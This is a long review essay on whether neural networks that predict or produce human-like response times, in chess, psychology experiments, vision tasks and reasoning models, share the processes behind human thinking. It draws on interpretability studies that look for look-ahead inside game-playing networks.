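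Even here, a general rule such as "retreats take longer than captures" could help a network predict thinking time. Each of these tests makes simple strategies less successful, and passing several would leave fewer explanations that don't involve look-ahead, but the tests can't show how a network passes them.

### Training on more of the process

Most networks that model human decisions have learned from choices alone. In *From DDMs to DNNs*, Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth (2023) propose also training them on process data, including response times, eye movements, pupil size and brain recordings. A network could receive these measurements as inputs, or it could have to predict them along with the choice, which the researchers expect would teach it about the process behind the choice.

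The researchers start from how people understand one another. Someone who accepts an apple immediately probably likes apples, while someone who hesitates may not care much. In one example, a household robot offers a person an orange, notices the hesitation and suggests an apple instead. This seems a sensible use of response times, but the robot needs only an accurate link between hesitation and preference, which an outcome-level model could supply.

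A network trained on human data might not learn the human process. Allie is already trained on response times as well as choices, and its time predictions could come largely from visible features of the game. Adding eye movements would rule out more shortcuts, because the network would also have to predict which squares people look at and in what order. If it predicted that a player would look at a square that matters only four moves later, it would have to represent that square as relevant in some way. But even if its outputs resembled the record of a person thinking, it could still choose its move by a calculation that doesn't use the predicted eye movements.

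Gopnarayan and colleagues recognize that networks might take shortcuts. They discuss an earlier network that learned to predict the behavior of simulated agents, and suggest that it may have relied on the distances between objects instead of working out what the agents believed. To guard against this, they suggest testing networks in choices and social situations unlike those in the training data. They also say that experiments are still needed to find out whether their proposal works.

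Training the network on choices and times from a simulated drift diffusion model instead of a person, as researchers have done, could make such an experiment easier to interpret. Researchers would know exactly which process produced the data, including the running total of evidence at every moment. They could check whether the network has an internal state that follows this total, and whether changing the state changes the predicted choice and time. If networks often match the simulated times without any such state, we should be cautious about what we conclude they learn from human times.

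### Search added from outside

Zhang and colleagues also built a version of Allie that does look ahead. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method in game programs that examines a limited number of promising lines. For each move, it works as follows:

1. The time head predicts how long a person would think.
2. The program multiplies this time by a constant c and rounds down to get the number of search steps.
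3. In each step, it follows a line of likely and promising moves to a new position, uses the value head to rate that position, and updates its ratings of the moves that led there.
4. When it has used up its steps, it chooses a move based on the updated ratings.

They set c so that the program took 50 steps on average. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, c would be 10, and the program would take 20 steps when it predicted 2 seconds and 120 when it predicted 12.

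For comparison, another version took 50 steps in every position. The researchers measured how closely each version matched the strength of its human opponents. They grouped the games by the opponents' ratings, estimated the program's playing strength in each group, and took the difference between that estimate and the opponents' average rating.

| Version of Allie | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against players rated 1,100 | Strength against players rated 2,500 |
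|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| 50 steps every time | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Steps set by predicted time | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

Most of the improvement came against strong players. With a rating difference of 193 points, the stronger side is expected to score 75%, so the version with a constant search would do badly against players rated 2,500, while the adaptive version was about their equal. Against weak players, search made Allie slightly too strong.

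The results also suggest that a modest search found useful things the network had missed, whatever look-ahead its layers may contain. The version without search picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes plays an unlikely mistake. But another version, which imitated a player rated 2,500 and always chose the most probable move, still reached only 2,260 against opponents of that strength.

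Search made Allie's moves only slightly more human. Its most probable move matched the person's 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it, whether the number of search steps was fixed or varied. The improvement was concentrated among players rated 2,300 or higher. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that search is crucial for modeling experts, which is plausible because expert moves often depend on calculation. However, experts also play good moves, so any method that helped the program find good moves might match theirs more often. The two kinds of search also matched people's moves equally well, so these figures don't show that allocating search according to human thinking time makes it more like human thought.

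The advantage in strength is better evidence that predicted time is a useful guide to where search helps. It fits the finding that people tend to think longer where thinking has more benefit. But Zhang and colleagues didn't try allocating the same number of steps by a simpler rule, such as one based on the number of plausible moves. According to *Giraffe* (2015), virtually all chess programs at the time used simple heuristics to set their thinking time, so a simpler rule might have achieved much of the gain.

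In this version of Allie, the amount of computation rises with human thinking time. The number of search steps is almost exactly proportional to the predicted time, so its correlation with human times must also be about 0.7. This correlation comes entirely from the time head, which makes its prediction before the search begins. Any other process that ran for the same number of steps would produce the same correlation. A researcher who counted the steps without knowing how the program worked might mistake the correlation for a sign that its search resembles a person's.

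Adaptive Allie uses its predicted thinking time to set the number of search steps, whereas the planning model for four-in-a-row predicted time from the search it had already done. Human players can stop early if the position turns out to be simple, or keep going if they discover a problem. Adaptive Allie can't do either, because nothing it finds during the search can change the number of steps. If the time head predicts a long thinking time before an obvious capture, the program will carry out a long search and then make the capture.

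## Look-ahead found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can examine a network's internal states for evidence of look-ahead, which accurate predictions of thinking time alone do not establish. In networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, they have found states that represent future moves and affect the output. However, engineers trained these networks to win, not to predict human behavior.

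### Reading activations and replacing them

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous set. A probe is a simple formula trained to read a particular fact from the activations. To check whether a chess network represents threats to the queen, for example, a researcher records its activations on thousands of positions, labels each position by whether the queen is under threat, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to the labels. If the probe can then identify threats to the queen in new positions, the activations contain information about those threats.

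A probe might compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers also train one on a network with random connections, or on the raw board. A more serious problem is that the network may contain the information without using it to produce its output. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of chess players with a given rating. Their probes identified 172 features of a position, such as threats and control of squares, with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Yet in a set of positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones, it chose the best move only 14% of the time when imitating players rated below 1,200. Retraining just the output layer raised this to 83%, so the activations already contained most of what the network needed to choose better.

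Activation patching tests whether the output depends on particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in one detail, then reruns it on the first, replacing some activations with those from the second. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that affects the output. A related method, ablation, sets part of the network to zero.

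Researchers often measure the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to a move. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, and a fall of 0.55 lowers it to 37%.

### A future move in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a network with search, but they used only the network, which picks a move in one pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

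Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning line at least three moves long, counting both players' moves. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate.

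For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position by changing one small detail, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, because a change that disrupted a simple rule of thumb would probably affect both networks alike.

They then patched one square at a time. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. But in the middle layers, the network depended heavily on the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example). Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, reduced them by an average of only 0.55.

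Attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares, help explain how a future move affects the present one. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling that connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

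Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could travel between. The researchers blocked the heads for the type of piece that would be on the third move's square, so that these heads could not carry information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This suggests that the network uses information about what the piece could do after it arrives.

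A probe on Leela's network that received the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. Its accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, because the test used only puzzles that Leela had solved and that had only one good line.

Together, the results are strong evidence that Leela uses representations of future moves in these puzzles, but weaker evidence that it searches. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines, and they found no similar effect for the opponent's reply, perhaps because it was usually obvious. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. Some of what they found may therefore be specialized for sacrifices, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

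The network can represent the first and third moves at the same time, on different squares, so it doesn't have to play through the moves one by one. Like Allie, it uses the same layers for every position, however difficult.

### How far ahead, and when it fails

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle, though how much depended on which moves landed on the same squares. Probes identified the seventh move's square poorly, but better than they did on a random network. The head in layer 12 also passed information back from the fifth move, which suggests a mechanism that isn't limited to one distance.

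Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network favor the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, which the earlier study did not show. Cruz still couldn't determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

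The network can also represent the right continuation and play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, connected Leela's output layer to each earlier layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Patching and probes gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, so a failure to look ahead doesn't seem to explain these mistakes.

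The last layers seem to favor safe moves too strongly. In 68% of these puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had missed before but failed 129 that it had solved before.

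A newer version of Leela has similar blind spots. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 29% and another move 36%. The paper traces this to the network giving too much weight to defense, although this was a single case. It also finds that the network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel.

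### Sokoban, where extra steps help

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Researchers can therefore give it extra computing time by showing it the same board repeatedly before letting it move.

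Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then changed the activations to make the network plan a longer route in specially designed levels where it normally took a short one. For box routes, this worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for changes based on random probes.

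In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a network of the same design, using difficult standard levels. Their results show how far a probe's accuracy can differ from its effect on behavior. The prediction score runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both misses and false alarms.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
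|---|---|---|
| Where each box will go | 86 | 49% |
| Where the player will go | 72 | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% |

The network apparently plans mainly in terms of boxes, and the player's route may follow from that. But the table doesn't rule out a role for the player's route. Bush and colleagues changed behavior in at least 90% of attempts with a similar probe, although their levels were much simpler and offered two clear routes.

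Giving the network six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the plan that the probes could read became longer and more accurate. Bush and colleagues also found that, during training, the network began to benefit from extra steps at about the same time as the probes could first read plans in it. This supports the idea that the network uses the extra steps to plan.

Unlike with Leela, researchers can therefore ask which problems require more work. Levels that the network solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. But the number of steps was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program called A* had to examine, so the network probably isn't running anything like A*.

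The two groups disagree about what it does instead. Bush and colleagues, working mainly from examples, describe a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, dropping routes that fail. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network revises its plan, but did not find that it compares the values of several plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies groups of activations that represent near and more distant future moves in each direction, and studies how the network extends a plan from them.

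The network can also delay its actions. At the start of a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were less accurate than usual when it started circling, and improved faster than usual while it continued. Making it wait six steps before its first move eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

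The Sokoban network's delay is closer to a human pause than anything in the chess programs that predict thinking time. It seems to depend on how far the network's plan has developed, whereas Adaptive Allie sets its search time before it starts searching.

### Networks trained on people

Much of the method carries over to networks trained on human games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one design for both Leela and Maia-3, a program that predicts human moves. The design keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers can patch the squares of future moves in either network. This would be harder with Allie, which reads the game as a list of moves and has no activations set aside for a square such as h4.

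Leela shows that a network can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but it is less certain that training on human data teaches a network to do this. Leela learns from the results of a search, so its training rewards finding moves that only a search would reveal. A network that predicts human moves benefits from looking ahead only where people looked ahead to choose their moves, and one that predicts thinking times can get much of its accuracy from the clock.

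In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed Maia-3's attention heads one at a time at rating settings from 700 to 2,500. At higher settings, moves that attack the king and queen at once depended more on heads in later layers. The average shift was between half a layer and almost a full layer, out of eight. This doesn't show that Maia-3 looks further ahead when it imitates stronger players, because a later layer doesn't necessarily represent a later move. If it did, the shift should have been largest for checkmates in three moves and smallest for checkmates in one, but it was about the same for both.

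### A test for a time head

No published study appears to have probed or patched the part of a network that predicts thinking time. Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock information their network receives, but did not edit its activations directly. Their network would be a good candidate for such a study because it uses the Maia-3 design, its time head takes activations from all 64 squares as input, and the trained network is public.

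A test could use pairs of positions like those suggested earlier, where a bishop sacrifice works or fails depending on which of two neighboring squares a black knight is on. Suppose that after the black king captures the bishop, White's queen has to move to h5. The knight guards h5 in position B but not in position A, so the attack wins only in A. The test could then work as follows:

1. Collect hundreds of such pairs in which a deep search gives different results, but a shallow search and a small time-predicting network treat both positions almost the same.
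2. Give both positions the same clocks, ratings and recent move times, and ask the full network how long people take before playing the sacrifice.
3. Where the predictions differ, run the network on A while replacing the activations at h5 with those from B, one layer at a time.
4. Do the same for other squares, and repeat the test in the opposite direction.

The effect of a patch is

share transferred = (patched time − time for A) / (time for B − time for A)

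For example, the network might predict 12 seconds in A, where people who sacrifice the bishop have probably checked that it works, and 4 seconds in B, where they probably haven't. If patching h5 reduces the prediction for A to 7 seconds, the patch has transferred 5/8 of the difference.

A large effect at h5 in the middle layers, and little effect at unrelated squares, would be good evidence that the predicted time depends on a future move. The comparison should leave out the altered piece's own square, because patching it in the first layers turns A into B. Researchers should also include pairs in which the knight moves but doesn't guard h5. If patching h5 has the same effect there, the network is probably responding to the piece's location and not to the attack.

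The test uses the same move throughout because a patch could otherwise change which move the network predicts, and the predicted time would change because people usually play the new move faster or slower.

If the full network predicts the same time for A and B, it probably hasn't learned to use this kind of look-ahead for timing. It might still use look-ahead to predict moves. Researchers could check this by patching h5 and seeing whether the move probabilities change. If the predicted times for A and B differ but patching h5 doesn't affect them, the network may store the relevant information elsewhere or spread it over several squares.

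The test would also need human response times for both positions, with different people seeing each one. Stronger players are more likely to notice that the queen isn't safe on h5, so their times should differ more between A and B. If the network has learned this from their games, patching h5 should change its predictions more at a rating of 2,400 than at 1,200.

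## Response times read from networks not trained on them

The chess program Allie learned to predict how long people think by training on records of their thinking times. Other researchers have obtained response times from networks that were not trained to predict them. One method uses a formula to convert the probabilities a network gives to the possible choices into a time, without using any steps that led to those probabilities. Another uses a network that works on a problem in steps, and measures how long it takes to settle on an answer.

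### A language model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as a text transcript. In one experiment, a person repeatedly picks one of four options, and the transcript lists every pick and the points it earned. Centaur receives the transcript up to a given choice and assigns a probability to each option. For people left out of the training data, it predicted choices better than specialized cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

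Centaur doesn't output a time. To get one, Binz and colleagues used Hick's law, which says that response times rise in a straight line with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option and the result is in bits. Suppose that people need 300 milliseconds to see the options and press a key, plus 150 milliseconds per bit:

time = 300 + 150 × entropy

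| Probabilities of the options | Entropy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 450 ms |
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits | 370 ms |
| 99%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 312 ms |
| 25% each for four options | 2 bits | 600 ms |

These are predicted times, like those of the table program. They do not measure how much processing Centaur does, because it makes one pass through its layers for each choice, whether the probabilities are 50% or 99%.

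### Two kinds of uncertainty

Under Hick's law, the time people take to choose a response grows roughly logarithmically with the number of alternatives, so going from two alternatives to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, the original data date from 1885, when Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger assigned to the numeral they saw. William Hick and Ray Hyman later studied how response times grow in such tasks.

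In those experiments, people are uncertain about which numeral will appear, but once they see it, only one finger is correct, and they rarely lift the wrong one. A model that accurately predicted their choices from the numeral would therefore give nearly all the probability to the correct finger, whether there were two possible numerals or ten. Its entropy would be close to zero in both cases, so the formula would predict no difference in time and fail to reproduce Hick's result.

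Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty that remains about a person's response after the person has seen the options. People plausibly take longer when their choices are harder to predict, but Hick's experiments don't establish this.

Hick's law also doesn't identify the process behind response times. Hick thought of a person as a communication channel that can carry a limited amount of information per second. The psychologist Donald Laming, quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, objected that people in these experiments respond to one stimulus at a time, so they can't use the efficient coding that the theory of such channels assumes. The law may not hold for everyone, since *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of alternatives didn't affect the response times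 of well-trained people.

### How much of the fit comes from entropy?

Binz and colleagues collected nearly 4 million response times from some of the experiments and tested how well each model's entropies accounted for them. The conditional R² was 0.87 for Centaur, 0.75 for Llama without the extra training and 0.77 for the cognitive models. They concluded that Centaur can predict more than people's choices.

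A conditional R² of 0.87 means that the model accounts for 87% of the variation, counting differences between groups in the data, such as some people being slower than others at everything. A marginal R² includes only the variation that the predictor, here entropy, accounts for.

Suppose Ann takes 500 milliseconds for an easy choice and 520 for a hard one, while Ben takes 1,000 and 1,020. The difficulty of the choice accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in these four times. Difficulty and each person's own average together account for all of it. Similarly, *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reported a marginal R² of 0.004 and a conditional R² of 0.604 for response times when people compared pairs of solutions to a problem, so nearly all of the explained variation came from differences between participants.

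Much of Centaur's 0.87 could come from the same source. Binz and colleagues don't report a marginal R² or say which differences between people or experiments their analysis allowed for. Differences between experiments probably contribute too, because a simple key press takes much less time than a choice between complicated gambles.

The paper's Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two analyses, suggest that Centaur's lead over the other models is small. That lead might otherwise seem safer evidence, since all three analyses could presumably draw on the same differences. The logarithm of the Bayes factor for Centaur over Llama was about 53,800. Spread over 4 million response times, that makes each one about 1.4% more probable on average under the Centaur analysis. If the unexplained variation had fallen from 25% to 13%, as the R² values imply, each should have been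 almost 40% more probable. Compared with the cognitive models, the improvement is only about 0.4%.

This rough calculation assumes natural logarithms, normally distributed errors and the same response times in all three analyses. But the discrepancy is so large that most of the gap in R² probably comes from how the analyses estimated differences between people or experiments, not from better predictions of individual times.

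The figures also depend on the form of the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), the conditional R² was 0.58 for Centaur, 0.40 for Llama and 0.38 for the cognitive models. That version doesn't mention taking logarithms, whereas the published analysis relates the logarithm of time to the logarithm of entropy. A straight line between the logarithms is not strictly Hick's law, because it makes time proportional to a power of entropy, with no fixed 300 milliseconds. It therefore implies that a completely predictable choice should take no time.

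### What choice probabilities leave out

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that even a perfect fit would reveal nothing about processing. Training made Centaur's probabilities match people's choices, and the entropies are computed from those probabilities alone, so any other model with the same probabilities would fit the response times equally well. On this view, the high R² shows only that Centaur predicts choices well.

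I think this is correct about the network. The formula also gives 370 milliseconds for a printed table that lists 90% and 10% for some choice. But in the drift diffusion model, two people can be equally accurate even though one takes four times as long to decide. Their choices have the same entropy, so the formula gives both people the same time.

Da Pelo and colleagues go a little too far when they say that perfect choice probabilities would, by definition, perfectly predict response times under Hick's law. If people respond more slowly when their choices are less predictable, that is an empirical finding about people, and Centaur's probabilities may be a useful way to study it.

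Their own framework scores timing by comparing how long the model and people take:

score = 1 / (1 + |model time − human time| / human time)

They gave Centaur no score for this. But in the supplement to their paper, Binz and colleagues say that Centaur needs about 30 minutes to simulate an experiment that takes a person about 20, which they count as almost real time. The formula would give 0.67. A computer one and a half times as fast would raise the score to 1 without changing how Centaur chooses. As with the scanning and halving programs, the total matters much less than which items take longer. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's speed depends on its hardware and that its responses all take the same time, while people's do not.

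### Doing a task and predicting someone who does it

Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, in which people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting and trusting the more reliable experts, and the new model fitted as well as Centaur. This is a sensible use of an outcome-level model, much like the use of the network that revealed faults in the four-in-a-row model, and it doesn't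 require Centaur to reach its choices the way people do.

Others doubt that even Centaur's choices resemble a person's. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes tests in which Centaur produced a whole series of choices, instead of predicting the next choice from a person's real history. When the rewards of two options were reversed partway through, some runs did not adapt. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had found humanlike exploration in a task of the same kind, so the result may depend on how researchers run and measure the simulation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the network lacks basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

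Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, base their criticism on Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that knows exactly which procedure an agent follows in any experiment. The demon compares Centaur's procedures in all 12,720 pairs of the 160 experiments and finds that they are always the same. Centaur receives the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and predicts how it continues. Only the person in the story, not Centaur, is gambling or searching their memory for a digit.

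This distinction is useful and also applies to the chess coach who predicts a pupil's hesitation, but the demon's comparison seems too coarse. "Predict the next word" describes Centaur's task, while strong equivalence depends on the intermediate states Centaur uses to perform it. The chess network Leela also puts every position through the same layers, yet researchers found internal states that represent particular future moves. Centaur might likewise represent the value of each gamble when it predicts a gambler's choice. Binz and colleagues suggest examining its internal representations further, which would be more informative than another regression on entropy.

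### A network that takes time to settle

In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) derived response times from the activity inside a network before it answers. They used a recurrent network, which processes an image repeatedly, changing its internal state at each step. They trained it only to give correct answers, without using human response times. In one task, the network had to decide whether two dots in an image of outlined objects were on the same object.

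At each step, the network's output represents how much evidence it has for "yes" and for "no". When there is little evidence for either, its uncertainty is high. The response time is the area under the curve of uncertainty over all T steps:

time = ∫₀ᵀ uncertainty(t) dt

Suppose a network's uncertainty over four steps is 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for one image, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The sum is 1.5 for the first image and 2.4 for the second. The final uncertainty is 0.1 for both, so a formula that used only that value would give them the same response time.

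This response time measures how long the network's output stays uncertain, rather than the number of steps the calculation covers, which is the same for every image.

The researchers tried this on four tasks:

| Task | What slows both the network and people | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | More distance between the dots | 0.31 |
| Which basket will a falling ball land in? | Obstacles where a small shift would change the result | 0.31 |
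| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | A longer path | Not measured |
| Is a scene natural or made by people? | A scene that is hard to classify | 0.19 |

The correlations are modest, accounting for about 10% of the variation in the first two tasks and 4% in the last. But they are calculated across individual images, and human response times had no influence on the network.

The network's activity also suggests why some images take longer. In the task with two dots, activity started at the dots and gradually spread until it filled the object, so the network's times depended on the object's shape as well as the distance between the dots. The times correlated at 0.80 with a distance measure that accounts for narrow parts and nearby edges, and at 0.45 with straight-line distance. Researchers think people's attention spreads through an object in a similar way, and the first measure also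 predicts human times better.

The network did not fully reproduce the pattern of human response times for the scenes that were hardest to classify. In mazes, people are slower when the path has more T-junctions, but the researchers found no such effect in the network. They suspect this is because the network can explore any number of paths at once.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

Other networks stop after a varying number of steps, which serves as their response time. At each step, RTNet, which Farshad Rafiei, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev published in 2024, draws new random connection strengths, processes the image again and adds the resulting evidence for each answer to that answer's running total. It responds when one total reaches a threshold. An unclear image tends to produce conflicting evidence, so it usually takes more steps. Like people, RTNet can give different answers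 and times for the same image on different occasions. In a task with images of digits, its times for individual images correlated with those of 60 people.

The network in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) also makes random decisions, but stops when the entropy of its possible answers falls below a threshold. When an image looks like both a 4 and a 7, the network's answers are mixed and its response times are longer and more variable. Like people's response times, the network's usually have a long tail of slow responses, which becomes less pronounced as the task gets harder. Changing the threshold reproduces the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The network's times are in arbitrary units, so they can match the pattern of human times but not their length in seconds.

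Entropy plays a different role here than in the analysis of Centaur. A sampling network starts with more entropy when it has ten possible answers than when it has two, so it needs more evidence to reach the threshold. It can therefore slow down as the number of alternatives grows even if it almost always gives the right answer, as people did in Hick's experiments.

### Stronger evidence that different processes can still share

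When a response time depends on how a network processes its input, the time can be wrong even if every answer is right. The recurrent network classified 99% of the mazes correctly, but it could have done so while settling just as fast on long paths as on short ones. Its longer settling times on longer paths are therefore evidence beyond its accuracy. Centaur's choice probabilities determine the order of its predicted times, so the times cannot be used to detect a wrong process behind the right probabilities.

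But as in memory search, different processes can produce the same times. Suppose a path through a maze is 20 squares long and has no side branches. A person who follows it one square at a time needs 20 steps, and so does a network whose activity spreads by one square per step. Both need 40 steps for a path twice as long. If the 20-square path has a side branch, and the person goes five squares into it before turning back, the person needs 30 steps. The network still needs 20, because its activity spreads along both branches at once. An experiment that varied only the length of the path would miss this difference.

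The sampling networks have this problem too. Almost any process that gathers evidence until it has enough will be slower on unclear images and will make more mistakes if it stops sooner. The drift diffusion model, RTNet and the network with the entropy threshold can all produce both effects, though their internal steps differ. To choose among them, researchers need images for which the models predict different times, or evidence about the steps.

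For the network that fills in objects, an intervention test would be fairly simple. Researchers could hold its activity at zero for ten steps at one spot on the only route between the two dots. If the decision depends on activity spreading along that route, the network should stay uncertain for longer. Doing the same at a spot in the object away from the route should delay the decision much less. With people, experimenters could narrow the object at the same two spots and check whether only the narrowing on the route slows them down.

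## Reasoning models: written steps compared with human response times

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The written steps are called a trace, and its length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network makes another pass through its layers for every token, so trace length measures how much computation the model does. Allie, by contrast, only outputs a time, and Centaur's times come from a formula.

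In November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in PNAS. They gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, then compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the model's traces. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens rather than seconds because the model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

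The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (such as working out who is tallest from a few comparisons), intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a hidden rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

De Varda (2025) reported that within a task, problems that took people longer also tended to get longer reasoning traces, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across the seven tasks, average time and average token count had a correlation of 0.97. When all the individual problems were pooled, the correlation was 0.92. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

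The 0.57 is the most informative of these figures, although it is the lowest. The 0.97 comes from only seven points, with arithmetic at the quick end and ARC puzzles at the slow end for both people and the model. People also answer ARC puzzles by editing a grid, which takes time no matter how little they think. The 0.92 mixes differences between tasks with differences between problems. A model that wrote 100 tokens for every arithmetic problem and 5,000 for every ARC puzzle would also score well on this measure, even if it didn't distinguish easy sums from hard ones.

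### A bird and a car

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes the exchange. In the first letter, Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism, and compared them to a bird and a car.

| Distance | Bird at 40 km/h | Car at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
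| 10 km | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 km | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 40 km | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1 because distance determines both, so we can't learn anything about wings or engines from it. The difficulty of a problem can produce a correlation in the same way. Adding six numbers takes more work than adding three for almost any system that handles them one at a time, so a person's response times and a model's token counts will rise together even if the two add in very different ways.

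De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about how much effort people and models spend on different problems, not about the algorithm they use. This is close to Marr's computational level. They described the correlation as an empirical phenomenon worth explaining. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the result more modest than it sounded in MIT News, where the researchers concluded that reasoning models have, in at least one important way, a humanlike approach to thinking.

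The correlation between trace length and human response time isn't trivial, since a model could solve every problem with traces whose length was unrelated to difficulty. But it does little to distinguish among systems that all do more work on harder problems. To tell those systems apart, researchers need to compare problems of equal difficulty, because systems that work differently may be slowed by different features of those problems.

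### Do the written steps record the computation?

Yueqing Hu, who also tested the match in two studies with other researchers, raised a different objection, that the trace might influence what the model writes next without accurately describing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be accurate for its length to reflect how much thinking a problem requires. People's spoken reports also leave out steps.

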